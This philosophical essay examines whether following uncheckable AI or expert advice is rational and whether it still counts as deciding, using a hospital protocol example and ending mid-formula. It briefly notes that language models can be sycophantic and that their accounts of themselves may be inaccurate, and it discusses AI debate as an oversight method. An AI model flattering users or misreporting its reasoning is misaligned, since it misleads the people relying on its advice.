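# Deferring to Expert Advice One Cannot Check, and Whether Deferring Is Still Deciding

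## Advice that cannot be checked, and what it means to defer to it

People base many of their beliefs and choices on what others tell them. A patient takes a drug whose chemistry she could not explain, and a minister sets policy using a climate model he could not read. Philosophers study this practice as testimony and expertise, economists and decision theorists study it as delegation, and lawyers study it through the duties of officials who rely on advice. AI systems are a new sort of adviser that can produce an analysis none of its recipients can follow.

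Suppose a hospital director must choose between two protocols, A and B, for treating the same condition. An AI system recommends B based on an analysis that neither she nor anyone on her staff can assess, and she adopts B. Was she rational to follow the AI? And who decided, she or the AI? These are separate questions, because she might have had excellent reason to follow the recommendation and still have handed the choice over, or she might have made the choice herself and made it badly.

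Testimony is another person's statement taken as a reason to believe what it says. Epistemic dependence means relying on someone else for the evidence behind one's own belief. The phrase comes from John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which argues that such reliance is often more rational than thinking for oneself. Deference is adopting an adviser's view or recommendation because the adviser gave it, not because one has assessed the case for it. Delegation is letting someone else choose on one's behalf. The director delegates if she has the system assign each patient a protocol on admission with nobody approving the assignments, and she defers if she signs what the system recommends. The only practical difference may be her signature, so the paperwork alone will not show who decided.

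### Persuasion and instruments

Suppose the AI's report had been two pages long and had shown, from the hospital's own records, that patients under B get their antibiotics an hour sooner and that each hour of delay is associated with more deaths. The director could follow that argument, and if she adopted B because she found the argument good, she would have been persuaded and would not have deferred. One way to tell the difference is to consider what happens if she later learns that the AI was faulty. She would lose her only reason for choosing B if she had deferred, but if she had been persuaded, she could keep her conclusion because the records would still support it.

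Philosophers of science describe this as a difference between first-order reasons, which are the evidence and its analysis, and second-order reasons, which are reasons to think the source is right. Real cases tend to involve both. Rolin reports in *Trust in Science* that Susann Wagenknecht studied research groups and found that members rarely accepted a colleague's result on trust alone. They asked questions, compared the result with what they already knew, and took the rest on trust. The director's position is harder because she can rely on almost nothing except the source.

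Her staff also accept readings from the laboratory's blood analyser without being able to say how the machine works. This differs from deference, though some cases are hard to classify. The staff choose what to measure, the laboratory calibrates the machine against samples of known concentration, and the clinicians work out what follows from the number. The AI's recommendation answers the director's own question, and nobody has a set of hospitals with known right answers to calibrate it on. Some philosophers would add that we trust people but only rely on things. Rolin traces this distinction to Annette Baier, who held that a person let down by someone she trusted may feel betrayed, not just disappointed. Deference as defined above does not depend on whether they are right, since the director can adopt a recommendation because the system gave it without believing that the system has any goodwill.

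### Counsel and command

People who obey orders also act without examining the case, and an order may use the same words as advice. Hobbes addresses this confusion in chapter 25 of *Leviathan*. A speaker who says "Do this" is giving a command if he expects no reason to be needed beyond his own will, and counsel if his reasons come from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes concludes that a person can be obliged to obey a command, for instance because he has covenanted to, but can never be obliged to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it falls on him. If he covenants to follow counsel, it becomes a command.

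By this test the AI's recommendation is counsel. The director who defers to it is like a soldier following an order in one respect, since she acts without going through the reasons. But if she learns that the adviser has made a mistake, she no longer has any reason to follow the advice, whereas a soldier may still be bound by a mistaken order. Hobbes's remark about covenants also applies to a hospital. If the board rules that the director must follow the system's recommendations, they become commands for her, whatever they are called.

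Other parts of the chapter fit her case badly. Hobbes says counsel cannot oblige anyone to follow it because the person who ignores it bears the harm, but here the patients bear it. She may well owe it to them to take good advice, so anyone who chooses for others has less freedom to ignore counsel than Hobbes allows.

Hobbes also expects a good counsellor to show his reasoning. He prefers to hear counsellors one at a time, because the hearer can then test each one's grounds "by frequent interruptions and objections", and he rejects advice that rests only on examples or the authority of books. An AI whose analysis none of the people it advises can follow fails that standard, however good its record. Hobbes concedes that where infallible rules exist, such as the rules of geometry in building, no amount of experience can equal the advice of someone who has learned them. He does not explain in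 this chapter how a ruler who knows no geometry would recognise such a person.

His first condition is that the counsellor's interests must not conflict with those of the person he counsels. He observes that natural objects act on the senses with no interest of their own, while counsellors often have private ends. The blood analyser is like a natural object in this respect. The AI is harder to classify, if only because the company that built it may gain from what it recommends.

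### Four ways for advice to go unchecked

Advice is uncheckable, in the sense that matters for the director, when the recipient lacks the competence, access or time to assess its merits before acting on it. According to Hardwig, a layman may not have made the relevant inquiry, may lack the competence to make it, may be unable to judge the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig thought that he could understand studies of how mass media affect voters but was not competent to judge them, and that he could not even read the books behind his belief in relativity. It also matters whether anyone else could check the advice, and when.

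People often leave advice unchecked only because checking it takes time or effort. Such advice becomes uncheckable only when time runs out. In Hardwig's example, a service station attendant reports that the oil is fine, and the driver could look for himself. The director, told that the pharmacy holds six weeks' supply of the drug that B requires, could send someone to count the boxes. If a count would catch any error, she does well to skip it whenever its burden *c* is greater than *pL*, where *p* is the probability of an error and *L* is the harm it would do. Scientists behave in much the same way, since according to Hardwig they do not repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems suspicious.

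Other advice can be checked by another expert or a tool, but not by the recipient. A patient who doubts her cardiologist can ask other physicians about him, but she then depends on them. Specialists are often in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

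The clearest case of a tool doing this work in an expert's place now comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and a few hours later OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more products to add up, with some minus signs for the determinant. There is a short cut for the determinant, so the number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n*-by-*n* table grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that the permanent has no such short cut and takes at least 2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω allows for a constant factor. A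 fixed power *n*^*k* is 2^(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* log *n* for every *k*, so no fixed power is enough.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, software that checks formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version about 73,000 lines, and the company released both before any human mathematician had checked the proof. Even so, the theorem was not in doubt. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean provides considerably more certainty than a journal would normally ask for.

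So people could know that the theorem was true before anyone had worked through the proof well enough to explain why. This gap is older than AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a graduate student in 1985 and then having no answer when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think the gap is ruinous because for them a proof becomes part of mathematics only when people have criticised and absorbed it. They have a point if the aim is understanding, but a reader who only needs to know whether the theorem holds loses nothing. The director's position is not quite the same, because a theorem stays true, while B may stop being the better protocol when the mix of patients changes, and someone who never understood why B was better will be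 slow to notice.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". That seems right, though the authority is now the checker, and the reader need not trust the AI that wrote the proof.

The reader must still confirm that the formal statement says what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a hard claim trivial is worse, because Lean will accept a proof of the trivial claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum,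 which means that the function's value at some single point *x* is at least as large as its value at every point *y*. If the order is swapped, so that for every *y* there is some *x* where the value is at least as large, the statement is true of any function, since *x* can be *y*. By October 2026, OpenAI had released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading a proof, but it requires knowing Lean, and people who don't know it have to rely on someone who does.

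The director has no such tool. To use one, she would need a formal statement of "B is better for our patients" and premises about those patients, and a logic checker cannot determine whether the premises are true.

Some advice can be checked only by following it and seeing what happens. When a mechanic says the carburettor needs rebuilding, an owner who cannot judge the diagnosis pays for the work and then finds out whether the car still stalls. If the AI forecasts that infections will fall by half within three months of switching to B, the director will also find out whether it was right, but only after she has switched. The result therefore helps mainly with later decisions, including whether to listen to the same adviser again.

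Sometimes even the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was right. Suppose 10% of patients die under A and 8% under B, and the hospital treats 200 patients under each. The expected deaths are 20 and 16, a gap of 4, but the gap has a standard deviation of about 6, so about one time in four B would show at least as many deaths as A despite being better. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 3,200 patients under each protocol. In fact the director adopts only B, so she never sees how the same patients would have done under A. Her case is mostly of this kind, which makes it much harder than the mathematicians'.

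### Believing the adviser and doing what it recommends

The AI has told the director that B will lead to fewer deaths and that she should adopt it. She can believe the first claim without acting on the second. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, B prevents 20 deaths but leaves 60 more people with lasting kidney damage. Whether to adopt B then depends on whether a death is more than three times as bad as a case of kidney damage, which no analysis of patient records can determine. A recommendation to adopt B depends on a judgment about this, and if the director simply accepts the recommendation, she accepts that judgment too, perhaps without knowing it was made.

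The two are not entirely separate. Rolin describes Torsten Wilholt's argument that accepting any uncertain hypothesis already involves a value judgement about how bad it would be to accept it wrongly and how bad to reject it wrongly. An AI that reports "B will lead to fewer deaths" once it is 90% sure has chosen a threshold that someone else might set at 99%. Still, a director can weigh the estimates herself only if she receives them with their uncertainty, rather than just "adopt B".

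Deciding here means settling what to do and answering for it, a working definition that leaves the disputed cases open. The director clearly answers for B, because her name is on the order and the board and the patients' families will hold her responsible if it goes wrong. She took both the forecast and the weights from the AI, so whether she also settled what to do depends on what settling a question requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

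## Hardwig's argument for trusting experts, and whether it extends to AI

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, have usually held that a good reason to believe something is evidence that it is true. Hardwig noticed that by this standard he had no good reason for most of his beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Only other people had the evidence. He still thought he was being rational, and in *Epistemic Dependence* he tries to explain why. If he is right about human experts, the director may also be rational in accepting the AI's forecast, but only if the argument still holds when an AI replaces the expert.

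### The argument

Suppose a cancer researcher has evidence that laetrile, a supposed cancer drug, does not work, and a layperson has none. Hardwig counts as evidence anything that helps establish the truth of a claim, including sound arguments as well as facts. The layperson may still have good reasons to believe that the researcher has done the work that would produce such evidence. If so, Hardwig argues, the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim itself. His formula for her position is that she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe that *p*, where *p* is the claim.

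Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert even if she could not gather, assess or understand the expert's evidence. In a complex culture, other people collectively know far more that bears on her beliefs than she could ever learn. If she needed all of that evidence herself, most of her beliefs would be irrational, and they would become less rational as other people discovered more. This is a strong argument against requiring everyone to have the evidence, but it doesn't establish whom she should believe.

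Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error, but Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal. A talented person could follow it on a few subjects, but anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even after reading up a little.

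Hardwig thinks a layperson can catch only the more obvious quacks, since she would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about her doctor. She can ask other doctors, but she would still depend on experts in the same way, through a longer chain. She would have good reasons to believe that a second expert has good reasons to believe that the first one has good reasons to believe that *p*.

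That is true, but a longer chain of dependence can be much safer. Suppose 20% of the cardiologists in a town are incompetent. A local physician would recommend 90% of the competent ones and 30% of the incompetent ones. A patient who picks a cardiologist at random has a 20% risk of getting an incompetent one. If the physician recommends the cardiologist, the risk falls to about 8%. If a second physician who has formed her own opinion also recommends him, it falls below 3%, but if she only repeats what the first physician told her, it stays at about 8%. The patient still relies on doctors, but she has good reason to call them before choosing a cardiologist.

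Hardwig's conclusion about who has the last word is more severe. A layperson can raise an objection, even a devastating one, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. The highest court of rational appeal therefore lies outside her, and she may have to accept that her objection is a bad one while it still seems good to her. But Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there can be evidence, such as "B will lead to fewer deaths." The recommendation "Adopt B" also depends on how bad kidney damage is compared with death, and his argument does not establish a higher court for that judgment.

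He also allows exceptions. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from others in the field. Such suspicions matter more to her than they would to another expert, who could test the arguments. She also cannot defer if she cannot find out who the experts are. If the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, Hardwig says she should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, adopt a belief she admits has no rational basis.

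The director cannot suspend her choice in the same way, because every patient will get A or B, but she can choose without settling on a belief. If two equally good advisers disagreed about which protocol saves more lives, she could leave that question open and rationally pick the protocol that would be easier to abandon later.

### Who knows the result of the charm experiment?

Hardwig then turns from rational belief to knowledge, using the physics paper by 99 authors, which reported an experiment on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that the team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places went through the photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find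 the 47 that involved charm. One of these groups had 40 members and spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

If the other groups worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, or seven careers of forty years each. A physicist working alone would die before finishing. The result would also be obsolete long before the physicist reached it, because Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. A longer life would not have been enough either, because the experimenters could not have made the revisions to theory that their result might call for, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

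To show how this affects knowledge, Hardwig describes a chain of five people, whom he calls by letters. Ann knows that *m*, and Ben knows that *n*. Carla knows that Ann knows that *m*, and she knows that if *m* is true then so is *o*. David knows that Ben knows that *n* and that Carla knows that *o*, and he knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. Emma knows only that David knows that *p*. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for *p*, and there may be no other way to find out that *p* is true, which raises the question of whether anyone knows that *p*.

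Hardwig offers two answers and leaves the reader to choose. The first is that David and Emma may know *p* vicariously, without having the evidence for it. Oddly, this means that if an eminent physicist tells Hardwig that a quark is a fundamental particle, he might know that it is without any idea what a quark is. The second is that the five of them know *p* as a community and none of them knows it alone. This keeps the old idea that whoever knows something has the evidence and understands it, but the knower is no longer a person. Hardwig suspects that the second answer is easier to accept.

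Hardwig also mentions the option, for a philosopher with enough courage, of denying that anybody knows the results of such experiments. Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, call the three options Hardwig's trilemma. They argue that laypeople have a practical interest in knowledge, since a person who merely has a true belief cannot justify it to anyone else. The director will face this problem when the board asks her why she chose B. But she does not need to know that B is better in order to choose it. If B is 80% likely to be better and would do little harm if it is not, she should probably adopt it.

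### Is an expert's word evidence?

Hardwig holds that the layperson's reason for believing *p* is very odd, because it is evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for *p*. He argues that the layperson's learning about the expert does not strengthen the case for *p*. He also argues that a chain of people who believe each other must end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a truth by investigating what other people believe. In a footnote, he considers two experts who disagree. If the layperson believes *p* only because the first expert does, the first expert's reasons count against the second expert's evidence, but hers do not.

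This seems to confuse the evidence that exists with the evidence that a particular person has. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. "Many experts say so" is a poor answer if someone asks what *the* evidence is that smoking causes lung cancer, but a perfectly good one if they ask what *my* evidence is.

The same point can be made with probabilities. Suppose the director starts out thinking that either protocol is equally likely to be better, and then an adviser who is right nine times in ten on such questions recommends B. She should now be 90% confident in B, and it is hard to see how the recommendation could justify that without being evidence. Then a second adviser, who works independently and is right eight times in ten, recommends A. The odds are 9 to 1 for B from the first adviser and 4 to 1 for A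 from the second, which combine to 9 to 4 for B, or about 69%. Contrary to the footnote, her reason for believing the adviser who favours B has counted against the one who favours A.

Hardwig was right that an expert's word adds nothing for someone who already has the expert's evidence and can read it equally well, but it can still be evidence for a layperson. In the same way, a football score in the newspaper is evidence for everyone who didn't watch the match. Hardwig concedes that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means, and says that most of his paper requires only that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. That weaker claim is correct and useful. If three consultants endorse B because they have read the AI's report, and none of them can assess it, their endorsements give the director no independent support for B beyond the report itself.

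Accepting that an expert's word is evidence matters, though, because evidence can be stronger or weaker. If the layperson is not sure how good the expert is, she can believe *p* less firmly than he does. Ward calls this weak deference, and contrasts it with strong deference, where she adopts the expert's degree of confidence. Whether she should also set aside her own reasons is a separate dispute.

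### How much vetting the argument requires

Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes consists in "passively and uncritically accepting what we are given to believe". Alvin Goldman objects that this leaves trust in experts blind, when laypeople can at least ask about an expert's record and what other experts think. Ward argues that Hardwig draws the wrong lesson from the fact that people mostly check experts through other experts. Ward sees reason to be sceptical of experts in parts of forensic science and psychology, because they vouch for one another although nobody has rigorously tested the main assumptions of their field.

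His example is the English murder case *R v Dallagher*. A witness who claimed expertise in identifying people by their ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that marks on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. The judge said the jury could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial without criticising that instruction, and the prosecution collapsed when the DNA in the mark turned out to be someone else's.

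Hardwig's phrase is stronger than his argument supports. The argument requires *good* reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and in a footnote he distinguishes these from merely believing it and from having some reason to believe it. A juror who believed the witness because the witness sounded certain had no good reason to think that ear prints identify people. So the layperson can accept *p* without assessing the evidence for it, but she still has to assess the expert. Hardwig doubts how much she can find out about the expert, but if she cannot tell whether anyone in a field knows what they are talking about, the premise is false for that field and she has no licence to defer there. His pessimism makes the argument apply to fewer cases, but does not make blind trust rational in the rest.

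### Trusting a person and relying on a thing

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig asks what a layperson must believe about an expert. As Rolin explains, the layperson must believe that the expert is honest as well as competent, since a competent expert can lie. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* similarly says that trust in a scientist rests on "the epistemic and moral character of the scientist". Hardwig had treated dishonesty in 1985 as an exception, a reason to stop deferring to an otherwise qualified expert, but by 1991 he counted honesty among the qualifications. This requirement is harder to apply to an AI, which may not have a moral character at all.

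Dormandy's introduction to *Trust in Epistemology* (2020) surveys what philosophers mean by trust. To rely on someone is roughly to plan on the assumption that he will do something. To trust him is to rely on him and, on most accounts, also to expect it *of* him. If a woman works late when it is her turn to wash the dishes, she may expect *that* her partner will wash them, because he usually does, without expecting it *of* him. Kant supposedly left his house so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. They relied on him without trusting him to be punctual, and would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had overslept.

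Philosophers disagree about what else trust involves. Some say we must take the people we trust to have good will. Katherine Hawley says we must take them to have a commitment, and she argues for this by considering when we distrust people. Most people do not rely on their colleagues to buy them champagne, but they do not distrust their colleagues about it either, because the colleagues never committed to buying any.

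On either account, the director can trust the company that built the AI more easily than the AI itself. The company has signed a contract, and its staff may care about her patients. The AI has made her no promise, unless the words of its report count as one, and nobody has shown that it bears her any good will. She can still rely on it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) allows more room for trust in AI. It uses a scheme that divides trust into four broad kinds, and argues that people can have at least three of them towards a system whose workings they cannot see, since people are opaque too and we trust them in all four ways.

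Whether the difference between trusting the AI and only relying on it matters depends on how testimony gives people reasons. On the view Dormandy calls reductionism, a hearer is justified by the balance of all her evidence that the speaker is likely to be right, and trust is at most part of this evidence. If this is correct, the director loses nothing by relying on the AI without trusting it. On the assurance view, the hearer's trust in the speaker can itself justify her belief, in some versions without further evidence. A system that can be relied on but not trusted could not give the director that kind of justification. She has little reason to regret this, because with patients' lives at stake she would also want evidence of a human adviser's record, however much she trusted him.

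### Does an AI have reasons?

In Hardwig's formula, the expert has good reasons to believe that *p*, but it is unclear whether an AI believes anything. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that present systems have no mental states, while admitting that some philosophers think otherwise. If Bell is right, the formula as it stands is false of the AI. One could repair it by saying that the director has good reasons to believe that the AI's output comes from a process that is usually right. This keeps the persuasive part of the original, that the layperson has grounds for thinking that the source gets such things right.

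The premise that the layperson may not understand the expert's reasons clearly holds for AI too, and may apply with more force. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models an explanation as a search through a network of knowledge, and finds that knowing more may make it harder to explain. It concludes that this could happen even if both sides communicated perfectly and wanted the same thing, so trust in AI may be needed permanently. Asking the AI to explain itself may not help either, because, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* points out, an explanation solves nothing for someone who does not trust it. If the director cannot tell whether the AI's account of its analysis is accurate, she is in the position of Hardwig's patient who checks one doctor by asking another, except that she is checking the AI by asking the same AI.

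The argument is hard to extend to AI because it assumes that the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. When Emma believes David, people further back in the chain understand *m* and *n*. With an opaque AI, there may be no such person. The hospital's clerks have the records, and the engineers know how they trained the system, but no person or group has the argument that leads from the records to B. So if the director knows that B is better, the human community cannot know it on her behalf, and Hardwig's more palatable answer works only if the AI itself counts as a member of the community.

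Inkeri Koskinen has raised this problem for science. Scientists handle what they don't understand by trusting a colleague who does, but nobody understands everything a neural network picks up in training. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies with the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists can rely on its predictions without anyone understanding how it arrives at each one, provided that trustworthy researchers have tested it and shown it to be reliable.

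This seems to be the right repair, but it means the biologist ultimately depends on someone who has evidence about AlphaFold2's error rate rather than about the shape of this protein. The repair works unusually well for proteins because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction. The director would need someone who had compared the AI's past recommendations with what turned out to be better for patients, which is much harder to establish.

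Hardwig's exceptions also have counterparts with AI. An AI might not lie to protect its reputation, but Bell mentions that language models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. If the director's question made it obvious that she preferred B, she has less reason to believe the answer, as she would if she had asked a consultant who hoped to be hired again.

### Expert, witness or instrument

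People who defend relying on opaque AI often compare it with an expert, such as a cardiologist whose advice patients follow without being able to see how he reached it. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that human researchers in science always risk being wrong when they generalise from data, so it may be too demanding to require full transparency of an AI before believing it.

In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) disputes the argument that because experts and AI systems are both somewhat opaque, both are "black boxes" and laypeople owe them the same blind trust. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she is also suspicious of language that makes comparing experts to AI systems tempting, such as saying that systems "make decisions" and "issue diagnoses".

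There is a good reason to agree with her about opacity. A cardiologist is opaque to his patient, but another cardiologist can ask him why he ruled out an alternative and can judge the answer, so it helps the patient to call the other physicians in town. An AI whose analysis no human can follow is opaque to everyone, so a second human opinion on its reasoning helps very little. This means the AI needs a different sort of check, but it doesn't show that nobody should defer to it.

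Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority, not to prove that it is an expert. Being such a source means, roughly, being much better placed than the user to be right. They also deny that a thing must be either an expert or a scientific instrument. If the comparison has that purpose, their defence of authority is compatible with Boisseau's objection to blind trust, because people can establish a source's authority by testing it.

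Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Experts or Authorities?* They argue that an AI cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But a person combined with an AI that she has successfully made her own can be both an expert and an authority, so trust and any duty to defer are owed to this hybrid.

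This account plausibly describes a radiologist who has used the same system for years and knows which of its readings to doubt. It fits the director badly, because neither she nor her staff can assess the analysis. It is doubtful that anyone at the hospital has made the system their own in the relevant sense, so on this account there may be no expert. Yet if the AI had been right in nineteen of its last twenty recommendations to similar hospitals, she would be foolish to ignore it. Hardwig does not define an expert precisely, but he says that sustained inquiry makes an expert's views less likely to be mistaken. Her reason to defer is that lower chance of error. Whether the AI also understands medicine matters mainly if understanding would help it detect when her hospital differs from the others.

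Perhaps the AI is more like a witness. Most philosophers hold that testifying requires an intention to communicate. Bell assumes that AI systems have no intentions, so their reports would only resemble testimony. Some have responded by widening the concept of testimony or epistemic authority, or by introducing a new concept. Bell thinks this does little to settle when anyone should believe an AI. He proposes treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses and seeing which conclusions carry over, as scientists do when they use one thing as a model to reason about another.

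The method works only where the model and the AI are alike in the relevant respect, and they may differ when witnesses agree. If forty hospital directors each ask their own consultant and all forty consultants favour B, their agreement is impressive because their mistakes would probably differ. If the directors all ask the same AI, one flaw in it could have produced all forty answers.

The remaining comparison is with an instrument, such as the hospital's blood analyser. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes AI systems as measuring instruments that learn. They blur the line between an instrument and an agent because they carry out inferences that scientists used to make themselves. She thinks one can say this without crediting them with much agency. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning,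 the training of large neural networks, is philosophically new.

Whether the system is called an expert, a witness or an instrument probably matters less than this literature suggests. Under each label, the director needs much the same grounds for believing the forecast, namely good reason to think it would be different if the truth were different. The label matters more for blame, because a hospital can hold an expert to account for bad advice but can only repair or replace an instrument.

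### Is a reliable process enough?

According to computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing an AI's results if its algorithm gives correct results most of the time. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a paper defending this view. On this view, making the algorithm more transparent may help people to trust it, but transparency is not a sufficient reason to rely on the algorithm and does not eliminate its opacity. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) describes a similar dispute between Baron and Fan. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an AI that nobody can explain if they have sound inductive grounds, while Fan holds that its opacity rules this out. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

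Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, disagree where the stakes are high. They accept that medical AI is often very reliable, but argue that its opacity undermines the doctor's knowledge. This may be because even a very reliable system can malfunction on a particular day, and a doctor who cannot check its output will believe it just as firmly then as on any other day. But a consultant can also have a bad day without his patient noticing. And a doctor who lacks knowledge in this strict sense may still do best to follow the system if every alternative is wrong more often.

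A more practical difficulty is that a system that is right "most of the time" may still often be wrong about a particular group. Suppose a system reads 1,000 chest X-rays, and is right on 99% of the 900 that come from adults and 60% of the 100 that come from children. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, and a children's hospital that knew only this figure would be badly misled. Opacity makes such a mistake harder to catch, because someone who understood how the system worked might guess that it would do badly on children. Without that understanding, the hospital can protect itself only by testing the system on children.

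The director therefore needs to know how often the AI has been right about hospitals like hers, and she will usually have to take the word of the people who tested it. Hardwig's conditions apply to these people unchanged. They must be competent to run the tests and honest about the results. If they all work for the company that sells the system, they have a stake in the results, and she may rationally decline to defer until someone else has tested it.

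## Judging an adviser whose advice one cannot judge

The director cannot assess the AI's analysis, so any good reason she has to believe its forecast must be a reason to trust the AI. Her conclusion is therefore a higher-order judgement, meaning one about whom to trust, on what and how far, rather than about whether B is better. Hardwig thought laypeople were badly placed to make such judgements. Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts*.

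Goldman's paper is about a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert herself. He compares her with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can make similar checks on a doctor or a physicist. He agrees with Hardwig that she lacks the expert's own reasons. But she may have other reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than the other's, and he thinks Hardwig paid too little attention to how she might get them.

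Goldman discusses five sources of evidence about experts: their arguments with each other, how many other experts agree with them, how people who evaluate experts rate them, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. He defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, many more than most people have, and can use them to answer new questions. Someone whom everybody considers an expert might therefore not be one. Under this definition, all five sources are ways of estimating how likely someone is to be right, and the director can ask how likely an AI is to be right without first settling whether it understands medicine.

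### Watching experts argue

Suppose two consultants debate the protocols in front of the director. Some of their claims will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning she cannot tell whether they are true, such as that the analysis adjusted properly for how ill the patients were. Others will be exoteric, meaning she can check them, such as that the pharmacy ran out of B's drug twice last year. Most of the important premises will probably be esoteric. She will also find it hard to tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion, so she can rarely accept it on the argument alone.

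But she may learn something from how the debate goes. If the consultant who favours B answers every objection, and the one who favours A never answers the objections to his own case, the best explanation may be that the first consultant knows more. Goldman thinks this is evidence, though not conclusive. He trusts speed and polish less, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. He cites Scott Brewer's point that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

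A language model's speed and polish are almost no evidence of expertise, because it can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not the reply is correct. Even having an answer to every objection is weak evidence, because this sign of expertise, which Goldman proposed, works only if people who know less tend to run out of things to say.

AI safety researchers have proposed a more structured form of debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge who knows less than either, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hope the systems will narrow a dispute the judge cannot assess as a whole until it depends on something she can check.

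For example, the system arguing for A might claim that B only looks better because doctors gave A to sicker patients. The system arguing for B might reply that the analysis adjusted for this, and the director cannot judge which is right. Then the first system claims that the analysis counted 212 patients with kidney failure as having healthy kidneys, because an old database left the field blank. A clerk can check this by opening twenty of those records. If the claim is true, the director has found a serious flaw in the analysis, even though she still does not understand the analysis itself.

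This works only if the dispute ends in a question she can judge. If it depends on a statistical question she cannot assess, she will probably side with whichever system sounds more plausible. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same flaw, and then neither will mention it, even if they disagree about other things.

Organisers can test the value of debate by holding many debates on questions whose answers they know and the judges do not. If the judges pick the right side 75% of the time, a verdict for B gives odds of 3 to 1 that B is right. If other judges do just as well after reading a single AI's recommendation, the debate has added nothing.

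### What agreement is worth

Many people would respond to the AI's recommendation by asking for a second opinion. Suppose the director starts out thinking the two protocols are equally likely to be better, and consults sources that are each right 80% of the time. If one source recommends B, the odds on B are 4 to 1, so she should be 80% confident. If a second source independently agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again to give 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second source copies the first, her confidence should stay at 80%.

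Goldman derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. Let *H* be the hypothesis that B is better, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and second adviser saying so. When the director hears from the first adviser, she should multiply her odds on *H* by

*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not-*H*),

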